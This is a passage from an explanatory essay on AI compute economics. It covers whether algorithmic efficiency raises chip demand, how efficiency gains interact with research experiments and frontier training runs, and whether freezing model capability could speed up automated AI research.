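He contrasts them with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek released six distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Distillation mainly has an access effect, since it passes on abilities that the larger model already has. The division isn't strict, because DeepSeek also used distillation from an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning.

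The access effect can also raise total demand for chips if enough new developers start training models. It matters most to companies with little compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that efficient methods help companies with less compute stay close to the leaders.

### The saturation objection

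Barnett's essay includes a counterexample to its own conclusion. The cost of computing, adjusted for inflation, fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computing became cheaper, spending on computers grew from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. That share declined after the dot-com boom ended, even though computing kept getting cheaper.

Barnett attributes this to market saturation. People who had never owned a computer or a mobile phone spent a lot to get one, but a second phone adds little for someone who already has a good one. The elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods was apparently above 1 in the early decades and below 1 afterwards.

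AI could go the same way once almost everyone has a good chatbot for routine tasks. A method that halves the compute per answer would then mostly reduce total compute use. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar limit for individual tasks. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer who finds a more efficient method has little reason to use the saved compute to improve accuracy further. When performance is near its maximum, the performance effect weakens, while the access effect continues and smaller developers catch up.

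Barnett thinks AI will avoid this if it can automate a large part of human work. He accepts that spending on compute would fall if progress stalled at the level of early 2025 chatbots. He and those who expected lower demand therefore disagree mainly about how much more useful AI can become.

### Chip sales and AI spending since 2025

The fall in demand that investors feared had not come by late 2026. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers, 110% more than a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expected total revenue to grow from $115.8 billion that quarter to about $130 billion the next.

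Spending by AI customers has grown as well. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. If both figures describe the same customers, their spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls the general pattern of cheaper tokens and higher spending a case of the Jevons paradox.

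If the lower price were the only cause, Bain's figures would imply a price elasticity of about 2.5, well above the threshold of 1. But Bain's analysts note that companies also moved to newer models and gave AI agents more complex tasks, which take more tokens. Some of the growth would probably have happened at the old price. Token prices can also fall because profit margins shrink, which saves no compute.

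Chip sales refute the prediction that total demand would soon fall, but they don't show that efficiency made it rise. For example, if Nvidia's data center revenue would have tripled in the year to October 2026 without better algorithms, then efficiency reduced demand for chips even though revenue more than doubled. Barnett's comparison of past efficiency gains with past spending has the same weakness, because investors were also putting more money into AI and developers were finding new uses for it.

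DeepSeek's release is an especially poor test of whether efficiency gains reduce demand for compute. If V3 was on trend, as Amodei and Barnett believe, companies that expected the trend to continue had already planned their chip purchases with such gains in mind. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its rivals could all adopt them at about the same time. There is therefore no obvious comparison group of similar laboratories that lacked the methods.

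It is also too early to rule out saturation, since spending on computers grew faster than the US economy for about four decades before its share declined. Some customers have already reached their budget limits. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month.

### Total spending and the experiment bottleneck

The dispute was about total spending on compute, and a rise in that total doesn't necessarily make experiments less scarce. Many of the additional chips serve customers, so researchers can't use them to test ideas. Greenstein, for instance, expected efficiency to increase demand for chips that run models, but not for chips that train them.

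Even when a laboratory buys more Nvidia chips for its own research and training, the same purchase can affect experiments differently depending on how the laboratory divides the compute. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example doubles its total from 1,100 units to 2,200. If it doubles the compute for both its frontier run and its experiments, an experiment at 1% of the frontier run's size grows from 10 units to 20, and the laboratory can still run only ten. If it leaves the frontier run at 1,000 units and puts all the new compute into experiments, it can run 120 experiments of 10 units each.

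Amodei's claim that companies put all their efficiency gains into smarter models suggests that large experiments would remain scarce. But he was writing about what companies spend on training models, and he didn't discuss whether their experiments grow along with the models.

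## More experiments or larger ones

Amodei was describing what companies do with efficiency gains when they train models for release. The researchers who develop those models face a similar choice whenever a better method frees some of their compute. They can:

- run more experiments of the old size
- run larger experiments, with bigger models or more training data
- repeat each experiment, or try it with more training settings, to get a more reliable answer
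- give the compute to a larger final training run

Larger experiments and extra repetitions make each result more reliable, but they don't increase the number of ideas a laboratory tests. More reliable results can save compute later by keeping a bad idea out of a large run. A larger final run produces a better model, but it also raises the scale at which new ideas have to work.

These uses can add up to more than the original saving. *Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a practitioner who improves a model so that it trains on one chip instead of two, and in half the time. The practitioner then trains it for longer and on more data, and tries a wider range of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The search uses more energy than a narrower search with the old model would have.

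The example is hypothetical and has no figures for the search, so suppose the old model took 20 chip-hours to train and the practitioner would have tried ten settings, for a total of 200 chip-hours. The improved model takes 5 chip-hours. If the practitioner doubles the length of training and tries 30 settings, the search takes 300 chip-hours. The expected saving was 150 chip-hours, but use rose by 100, so the rebound is 167%. The practitioner has run three times as many experiments but still answered only one question, which settings to use for the final model. At a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, the extra 100 chip-hours have to be taken from someone else's work.

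Wright and colleagues also point out that some methods save compute in one part of a model's life but use more in another. Distillation, for example, produces a model that takes less compute to run for customers, but the developer must first train a larger one. A company can therefore use less compute overall and still leave its researchers with less for testing ideas.

### Counting near-frontier experiments

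Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run helps to separate these cases:

E = x × K_res/K_tra

As before, K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute for the frontier run, and x is the gain from extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu introduced E because a laboratory with larger frontier models probably needs larger experiments, so its research compute alone may overstate how much it can test. If researchers can learn only from full-size tests, x is 1 and E is the number of frontier runs that would fit into the research budget.

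Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and its frontier run takes 20, so it can run five full-size tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes press reports that OpenAI also used more compute for research than for its frontier run in 2024.

Now algorithmic efficiency, A, rises fourfold. The research compute can do what 400 units did under the old method. If the frontier run still takes 20 units, its effective compute rises to 80. The laboratory can still run only 400/80 = 5 full-size tests. In symbols,

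E = x × (A × K_res)/(A × K_tra) = x × K_res/K_tra

Efficiency gains cancel out because they apply equally to the tests and to the run the tests are meant to inform. In a note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise say that better algorithms don't by themselves remove the bottleneck.

This result depends on the laboratory choosing to keep the frontier run at 20 units. If it wants a frontier model only as capable as the last one, the run takes 5 units and the research compute is enough for 20 full-size tests. If it instead doubles the run's physical compute to 40 units because the better method makes a big run more attractive, the research compute is enough for only 2.5 full-size tests.

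### The absorption share

The absorption share, θ, can describe this decision. It is the percentage by which the frontier run's effective compute grows because of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is A × K_tra, so if it scales as A^θ, the run's physical compute scales as A^(θ−1). If research compute and x stay the same, the number of near-frontier experiments scales as A^(1−θ).

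In the example, a fourfold gain in efficiency multiplies E by 4^(1−θ):

| Frontier run after the gain | θ | Physical compute | Effective compute | Full-size tests (x = 1) | Quarter-size tests (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability as before | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Twice the effective compute | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Same physical compute | 1 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| Twice the physical compute | 1.5 | 40 | 160 | 2.5 | 10 |

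For small gains, θ equals the rebound in the frontier run's use of compute. It plays the same role as ε in the elasticity rule, with the frontier run's effective compute as the service the laboratory wants. When θ is above 1, the frontier run shows a Jevons effect, and the laboratory can run fewer near-frontier experiments unless it also adds research compute.

As with any rebound, only growth caused by the efficiency gain counts towards θ. If a laboratory doubles its frontier run because it has raised more money, that growth does not count, because it would have had fewer near-frontier experiments even without the better method.

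The table also assumes that research compute stays at 100 units. If the laboratory instead has a fixed 120 units for research and the frontier run together, research gets whatever the frontier run leaves. The laboratory could then run 23 full-size tests with θ at 0 and only two with θ at 1.5. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't keep θ above 1 for long, because its frontier run would eventually take up every chip.

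### Learning from smaller tests

The last column of the table is for the case where tests at a quarter of the frontier run's size are as informative as full-size ones. This raises x from 1 to 4 and multiplies every count by four. Even the laboratory that doubles its frontier run can then run ten tests, twice as many as at the start. Unlike A, x doesn't cancel, because learning from smaller tests doesn't change the compute that the frontier run needs.

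Whitfill and Wu's example of x = 1,000, for runs a thousandth the size of the frontier run, assumes that one small run can replace one large run. In practice, a reliable answer may take several small runs. If it takes n runs, each a fraction f of the frontier run's size, x is 1/(n × f). For example, if each answer takes four quarter-size runs, x is 1 and there is no gain.

Small models do seem to need many runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters to learn how small a model can be and still help reveal a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors decline as it grows. With four hyperparameter settings at each size, they saw no pattern. With 64, the pattern was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and only with 256 did they get an accurate law. Small models are harder to tune because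 fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of the settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

Having to try many settings at the smaller size uses up much of the saving. By the same researchers' figures, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million each. But if researchers have to try 256 settings at the smaller size, and one run would be enough at the larger size, working at the smaller size cuts compute only by a factor of 4.

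Even 256 such small runs take very little compute compared with a frontier run, so their compute use matters less than how far their results carry over. Lourie and colleagues found that laws fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters worked reasonably well for one of 268 million. When they extended the laws much further, estimates from different samples of runs diverged widely.

They also tried their approach on where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. (These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range.) The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. They reached the same answer using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But they had to use some judgment, because when they fitted the two designs separately, the losing design appeared to overtake the winner at sizes larger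 than any they had tested.

Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to changes in the model and expect research on training data to need different techniques. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at leading AI companies already rely on small runs to choose training data. They found that the usual practice of using identical settings for every data set can be misleading, because a minor change in the settings can reverse the result. A fair comparison, they argue, would give each data set its best settings, but finding those takes an extensive search. They avoided the search by training the small models with lower learning rates, which means smaller adjustments at each training step. Across 23 data recipes, the relative results then agreed closely with those of large, fully tuned runs.

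Some questions are also easier to answer at small scale than others. *DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 data sets using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Researchers can use small models to predict, with little compute, which data will lead to the best scores on some benchmarks, such as MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects. Results on others, such as SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, are hard to predict at any size. The value of x for a laboratory therefore depends on what its researchers want to know.

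*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how well a chosen method will do is easier than finding out which of many new ideas will work. The same paper stresses that researchers have to run larger experiments to find out whether the results of small runs hold at a larger scale. A laboratory that wants to rely on smaller tests therefore still needs some large ones to check them.

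### Davidson's argument about the number of experiments

So far we have assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the frontier run. In his note for Forethought, Davidson doubts this and argues that the number of experiments limits research, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If AI systems automate research, better algorithms can then increase both cognitive labor and the number of experiments on a fixed stock of chips. The usual argument for a compute bottleneck assumes that one of these inputs stays fixed.

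Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. A laboratory with the same physical compute as in 2019 could now train 700 models of GPT-2's quality for every one it could train then. The gain may be smaller for small experiments in general, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds slower progress at small scale.

Davidson also sets out a sceptic's reply, which is that running more experiments at a fixed level of capability helps little if researchers need to know what works in the newest and largest models. They need near-frontier experiments, and the number of those is fixed. In Davidson's example, each experiment uses 1% of the laboratory's compute, so the laboratory can never run more than 100 at once, however efficient its methods become.

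Davidson and the sceptic disagree about how fast a useful test has to grow as the frontier run grows. Let b be the percentage by which a useful test's effective compute has to rise when the frontier run's effective compute rises by 1%. Davidson's claim corresponds to b = 0 and the sceptic's reply to b = 1. When efficiency improves, the frontier run's effective compute grows by a factor of A^θ, so a useful test needs A^(bθ) times as much effective compute as before. The same chips provide A times as much effective compute, so the number of useful tests they can run changes by a factor of A^(1−bθ).

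Suppose efficiency rises fourfold in the example that starts with five tests, and the laboratory uses the whole gain for a more capable frontier model (θ = 1). It can then run 20 useful tests if b is 0, ten if b is 0.5 and five if b is 1. If it also doubles the frontier run's physical compute, it can still run 20 tests if b is 0 and about seven if b is 0.5, which is more than the original five. Larger frontier runs cancel the whole benefit for experiments only if b × θ is at least 1.

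Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that experiments have to be near-frontier. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller share of the laboratory's compute. Second, over the ten years before he wrote, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments by the end. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms would have slowed, and it didn't.

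### What a sceptic can still answer

Davidson's historical argument is about the whole world, but the experiments that matter most may be those at a few leading laboratories. Suppose the laboratory in the example increases both its research compute and the size of its frontier run a hundredfold, to 10,000 units and 2,000 units. It can still run five full-size tests. If the leading laboratories grew like this while most other organizations fell behind, the worldwide number of near-frontier experiments could have dropped even if no leading laboratory ran fewer.

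Public data can't show whether this happened. Whitfill and Wu, who estimated how well labor and compute substitute for each other, had the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments.

If near-frontier experiments did become scarcer at the leading laboratories, other changes may have compensated. Laboratories hired many more researchers during the decade and learned from research on scaling laws how to get more out of small runs. Progress might have been faster still with more large experiments. The lack of a slowdown shows only that any shortage didn't outweigh the other changes, which is a weaker conclusion than Davidson's.

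However, part of this reply supports Davidson's view. If better extrapolation made up for the shortage, then x rose quickly enough to offset the growth of frontier runs, and he expects that to continue. The sceptic then has to argue that x can't keep rising. The difficulty of extrapolating very far from small models is some evidence for this, but Lourie and colleagues worked with models far smaller than those a large company would test on.

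Another reply comes from Josephson (2025), who suspects in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Davidson's argument overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. Leading laboratories now run experiments on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips, which is much less compute than GPT-4's training used but far more than was common for experiments a few years earlier. Josephson thinks experiments of this size may be large enough to reveal the most valuable methods, some of which show little benefit in small models, without constant full-scale runs.

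If Josephson is right, b is above 0, because useful experiments have grown along with frontier runs. But b could still be below 1. Mid-scale experiments may have grown more slowly than frontier runs, which would let a laboratory run more of them for each frontier run. Josephson gives no figures for the size of experiments over time that could settle this. Laboratories may also have run larger experiments because they had the chips, when smaller ones would have taught them nearly as much.

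The past decade is also an imperfect guide because the physical compute available for research grew enormously. Laboratories could run both more experiments and larger ones, so they seldom had to choose between them as strictly as they would have with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues raise a related problem with estimates of how strongly progress responds to research effort. These estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on the added compute.

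Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider it unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They write that if experiments do, the limited data available suggest a software intelligence explosion is not possible. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs for some purposes and may find ways to do it better.

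Their supplementary material lists several ways around a shortage of compute, including better extrapolation, approaches that need less compute, progress that requires no experiments, and experiments that use less compute because of better software. This is consistent with their note that efficiency gains don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because the two statements concern different experiments. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment on a model of a given capability, but not for an experiment at 1% of the size of a frontier run whose physical compute stays the same.

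Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report more about their research, including how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Together with the size of each frontier run, this breakdown would show whether research compute is keeping pace with the frontier. To show how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer, companies would also have to compare the results of their small tests with those of much larger runs that used the same methods, and include the ideas that failed.

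## Whether a lab can stop enlarging its models and keep the savings

A laboratory doesn't have to build a more capable model each time its methods improve. One proposal from the discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work is to freeze the frontier. The laboratory would keep training models of the same capability with less and less compute, which would set the absorption share θ to 0, and use the savings for more near-frontier experiments and more AI researchers.

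### Why acceleration takes less with a frozen frontier

Suppose that AI systems do all the thinking in research, that they never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and that the stock of chips is fixed. Let K_res be the compute for experiments and K_inf the compute that runs AI researchers. If the laboratory keeps putting its gains into more capable models, the number of AI researchers grows with A but the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't. Algorithmic efficiency then improves at the rate

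dA/dt = A^φ × F(K_res, A × K_inf)

As before, F is research output and φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If experiments and cognitive labor are complements (σ below 1), F approaches a ceiling set by K_res. Once F is near that ceiling, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ−1), which rises over time only if φ is above 1. A φ above 1 is hard to believe, because it implies that a fixed team of human researchers would also make ever faster progress without AI.

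With a frozen frontier, A multiplies both inputs:

dA/dt = A^φ × F(A × K_res, A × K_inf)

F has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of both inputs gives twice the output. The factor A can therefore move outside the function:

dA/dt = A^(φ+1) × F(K_res, K_inf)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^φ × F(K_res, K_inf). If the laboratory doesn't change how it divides its chips, F(K_res, K_inf) is constant, so growth speeds up whenever φ is above 0.

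For example, suppose φ is 0.2 and A doubles. Improvements are now harder to find, so it takes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much research output to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. The laboratory now has twice as much, so growth speeds up. If φ were −0.2, the laboratory would need about 2.3 times as much, and growth would slow down.

With φ at 0.2, equal weights on the two inputs and ρ at −0.4, a hundredfold gain in A lowers A's growth rate to about a tenth of its starting level if the laboratory keeps making its models more capable. If the laboratory stops doing so, the same gain raises the growth rate to 2.5 times its starting level.

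If a lab stops enlarging its frontier models, σ no longer determines whether growth accelerates, because neither input becomes scarce relative to the other. Duplicated work still matters, because if λ is below 1, the condition for accelerating growth becomes φ + λ > 1. With λ at 0.5, φ would have to be above 0.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows published estimates of an equivalent condition that fall on both sides of the threshold.

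### When experiments and AI researchers improve at different rates

The argument so far assumes that the same gain applies to experiments and to AI researchers. Most experiments are training runs, whereas AI researchers are trained models being run, so a method can save compute on one but not the other. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a language model needs, but Josephson's team found that it saved no training compute.

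Distillation can also reduce the compute needed to run AI systems that do research, without reducing the compute needed to test a new training method. Epoch AI estimates that a distilled model can be several times as efficient as the original and keep most of its abilities, but not if it is a hundred times smaller. A 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 49% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for the original.

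A more general version of the proposal therefore has separate efficiencies for experiments (A_exp) and cognitive labor (A_cog):

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)

When σ is below 1, the efficiency that grows more slowly limits research. If φ_cog is 0.2 and φ_exp is −0.2, for example, the efficiency of AI researchers grows faster than that of experiments, until research output depends almost entirely on the number of experiments. Both efficiencies keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Apart from the implausible case where φ_cog is above 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires both values to be above 0. If σ is above 1, only one value needs to be above 0, because the input that grows faster can replace the other.

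Training and inference efficiency have improved at similar rates so far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two estimates for training, of about threefold and fourfold a year, and one for inference, of about threefold. But these are averages for different sets of models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The two rates may also converge if experiments start to use more inference, for instance to generate training data.

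Cunningham and colleagues treat training and inference as two linked fields of research. Cheaper inference makes AI labor cheaper, but this speeds up research on training only as long as additional AI researchers keep finding better training methods. They cite a July 2026 test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

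### Research tasks that a frozen model cannot do

The fixed-frontier equation assumes that AI systems can already do all the thinking in research. If they can't, human researchers become the scarce input, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows. In its model, AI systems can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. However many AI researchers the laboratory runs, its output can't exceed

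L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the output of its human researchers working alone and σ here measures how easily one research task replaces another. With σ at 0.61, the paper's central value, a laboratory that freezes its frontier when AI can do half the tasks can never produce more than about six times what its human researchers would produce alone. If it waits until AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

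The model leaves out the compute for experiments, which could impose a lower limit. It also treats better performance on tasks AI can already do as an efficiency gain, so a lab with a frozen frontier could still benefit.

### How savings depend on the size of the training run

A lab that stops enlarging its models benefits only while researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute. They have done so for many years, but training runs also grew enormously over that time, and some methods save more compute in larger runs.

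In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small Transformer one at a time with older alternatives and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

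The researchers then trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with size, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. By contrast, a Transformer with older components improved with size at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

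Extending these trends to the typical notable training run of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | Treated as constant |

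On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. In very small training runs of about 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

Measured efficiency can rise without any new discovery. Suppose a lab trains ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because the Transformer's advantage increases with size, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. If the lab stops enlarging its runs, the growth relative to LSTMs stops too.

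Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much slower progress would have been with runs of a constant size. Using the higher figures in the 2025 version of Gundlach's study, it finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Even that rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

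### How strong the evidence is

The largest run in these experiments used about 10^18 operations, roughly one ten-thousandth as many as the 2023 runs to which the researchers extrapolated the trends. They acknowledge that small errors in the estimated slopes could change the result considerably. The ICML conference abstract gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure, although the share that depends on scale is nearly the same. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning at each size, which would narrow the gap.

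Some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also depend on scale. They estimate a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, increasing with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's post about the Gundlach study, argues that comparisons underestimate the gain unless each design is trained on the amount of data that suits it best.

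Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion with a model of 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold. From a review of the literature, the team attributes gains of 10- to 50-fold or more to methods that need large amounts of compute, above all the Transformer. Josephson still expects some progress on fixed hardware, because methods that work at any size can keep accumulating.

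Other evidence suggests that researchers can keep reducing the compute needed for a fixed capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took as much training compute as GPT-3 in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI infers from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. It also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or on the later stages of training, such as reasoning training, so their results provide little evidence about progress from either.

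*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, most of the progress came from using nearly 5,000 times as much compute, and methods shared across the industry added only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. These figures favor the fixed-frontier proposal, but the largest savings were for models well below the frontier. A developer of such a model can learn from a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A laboratory that stops enlarging its models can distill the ones it already has, but it will have no new, more capable ones to learn from.

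### When better methods need larger runs

Cunningham and colleagues show how scale dependence could stop progress at a fixed amount of training compute. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they consider

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100. Any further gain in A has no effect until the laboratory increases T, so capability stops at T².

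The same limit applies to a laboratory that wants to keep C at 100 and reduce T:

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute needed if C = A × T | Training compute needed if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

In the extreme case, the savings end once training compute has fallen to 10. Near-frontier experiments then stop needing less compute, even if AI researchers need less and less to run, and experiments become scarce again. Real methods probably fall between the two formulas. The Transformer, for instance, saves some compute even in small runs.

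Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation of the historical pattern that is more favorable to freezing. Labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were enlarging their runs and had little reason to look for methods that make the most of fixed compute. If chips became scarce for a long time, or if AIs doing research had to improve themselves on fixed compute, researchers might look for such methods and find them. Economists call this directed technical change. Academic researchers, who have much less compute, already work this way to some extent.

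Forethought likewise thinks the evidence could support either a lower or a higher forecast of progress with fixed compute. Past progress at a constant scale was slower than it appeared, which suggests a lower forecast. But if each increase in scale makes new methods useful, a laboratory that stops at a very large scale might have many undiscovered methods within reach, and researchers' experience at smaller scales would be a poor guide to how many.

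Epoch AI's essay gives a less optimistic view. It acknowledges that researchers could in principle find many methods that help at any scale, or new ones with very large gains at today's scale, but raises the question of why they haven't already. It argues that the need for larger training runs will probably be a strong constraint, and that there is more room for progress through better data, such as better practice tasks for reasoning training.

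### Using the savings for a larger model later

A lab might stop enlarging its models only temporarily, build up efficient methods and a large workforce of AI researchers, and then use both to train a much more capable model. The methods would then have to work at a scale at which the lab had never tested them.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought gives the example of filtering, which removes low-quality text from training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that filtering helps small runs but that, with enough compute, a model learns best from unfiltered data. A lab that chose its methods on small runs would have adopted filtering and then had to drop it as it scaled up.

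Small runs can also fail to show that an idea is good, so it matters a great deal how capable a lab's models are when it stops enlarging them. Training in reasoning works only if the model already gets some answers right, and Epoch AI thinks it would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A lab that stopped at that level could have had the idea without learning how valuable it was, while a lab that stopped at the level of GPT-4 would have been in a much better position to find out.

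It is hard to tell from existing models how common such cases are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates that better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of training compute. It also describes an alternative in which they add more at higher levels, but leaves testing it to future work. A laboratory could learn more by repeating Gundlach's approach with much larger runs and including changes to data and reasoning training.

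### Incentives to enlarge or hold

The main reason to keep enlarging models is competition. Suppose two laboratories with the same chips adopt the same method. If one stops enlarging its models and the other trains a more capable one, the second soon has a better product. The first would have to rely on faster research to overtake its rival later, and the rival may be able to copy what it finds. Epoch AI notes that an academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Some methods stay private, however. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability.

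More capable models also bring in revenue, which in Cunningham and colleagues' model pays for more chips, including chips for experiments. A lab that holds its capability fixed therefore gives up some future experiments. It may recover part of the loss by selling a model of the same quality for less. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could compete on price rather than capability.

Better models are also better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their estimates imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency while holding training compute fixed raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and that this increase improves AI researchers' productivity as much as multiplying their inference compute by 2 to 3.9. If the lab instead keeps its models at the same capability, and the efficiency gain applies equally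 to inference, it can run twice as many AI researchers of the old quality and twice as many near-frontier experiments. Training a more capable model therefore provides at least about as much cognitive labor, and up to about twice as much, but no additional near-frontier experiments. Which option is better for research depends on how scarce those experiments are. Cunningham and colleagues caution that their estimate of how much capability improves productivity is out of date and combines studies of different tasks.

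A chip shortage encourages a lab to stop increasing the compute used in its frontier training runs, but not necessarily to stop making its models more capable. Josephson points out that DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, yet used much of its efficiency gain to improve capability. Scarcity may also change which methods researchers look for. Epoch AI expects labs with little compute to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while labs with very large runs have more to lose from a failed experiment.

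The effect of an agreed limit would depend on what it restricted. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Under such a cap, laboratories could still use every efficiency gain to make their models more capable. If they bought more chips, they could also run more near-frontier experiments, because the cap would prevent them from using those chips for a larger frontier run.

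A limit on capability would be closer to the fixed-frontier proposal, since laboratories could use efficiency gains only to reduce costs or do more research. They could accumulate better methods while the limit was in force and apply them all at once if it ended. The gain in their next model's capability would depend on how well those methods worked in a larger run.

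## Estimates of how far researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor, σ, determines how much many more AI researchers could speed up work on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's note for Forethought discusses a value of about 0.7, which comes from data on American factories. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their data, compute and labor look like strong substitutes if research depends on the amount of compute, but like strong complements if it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments.

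### Inferring σ from prices

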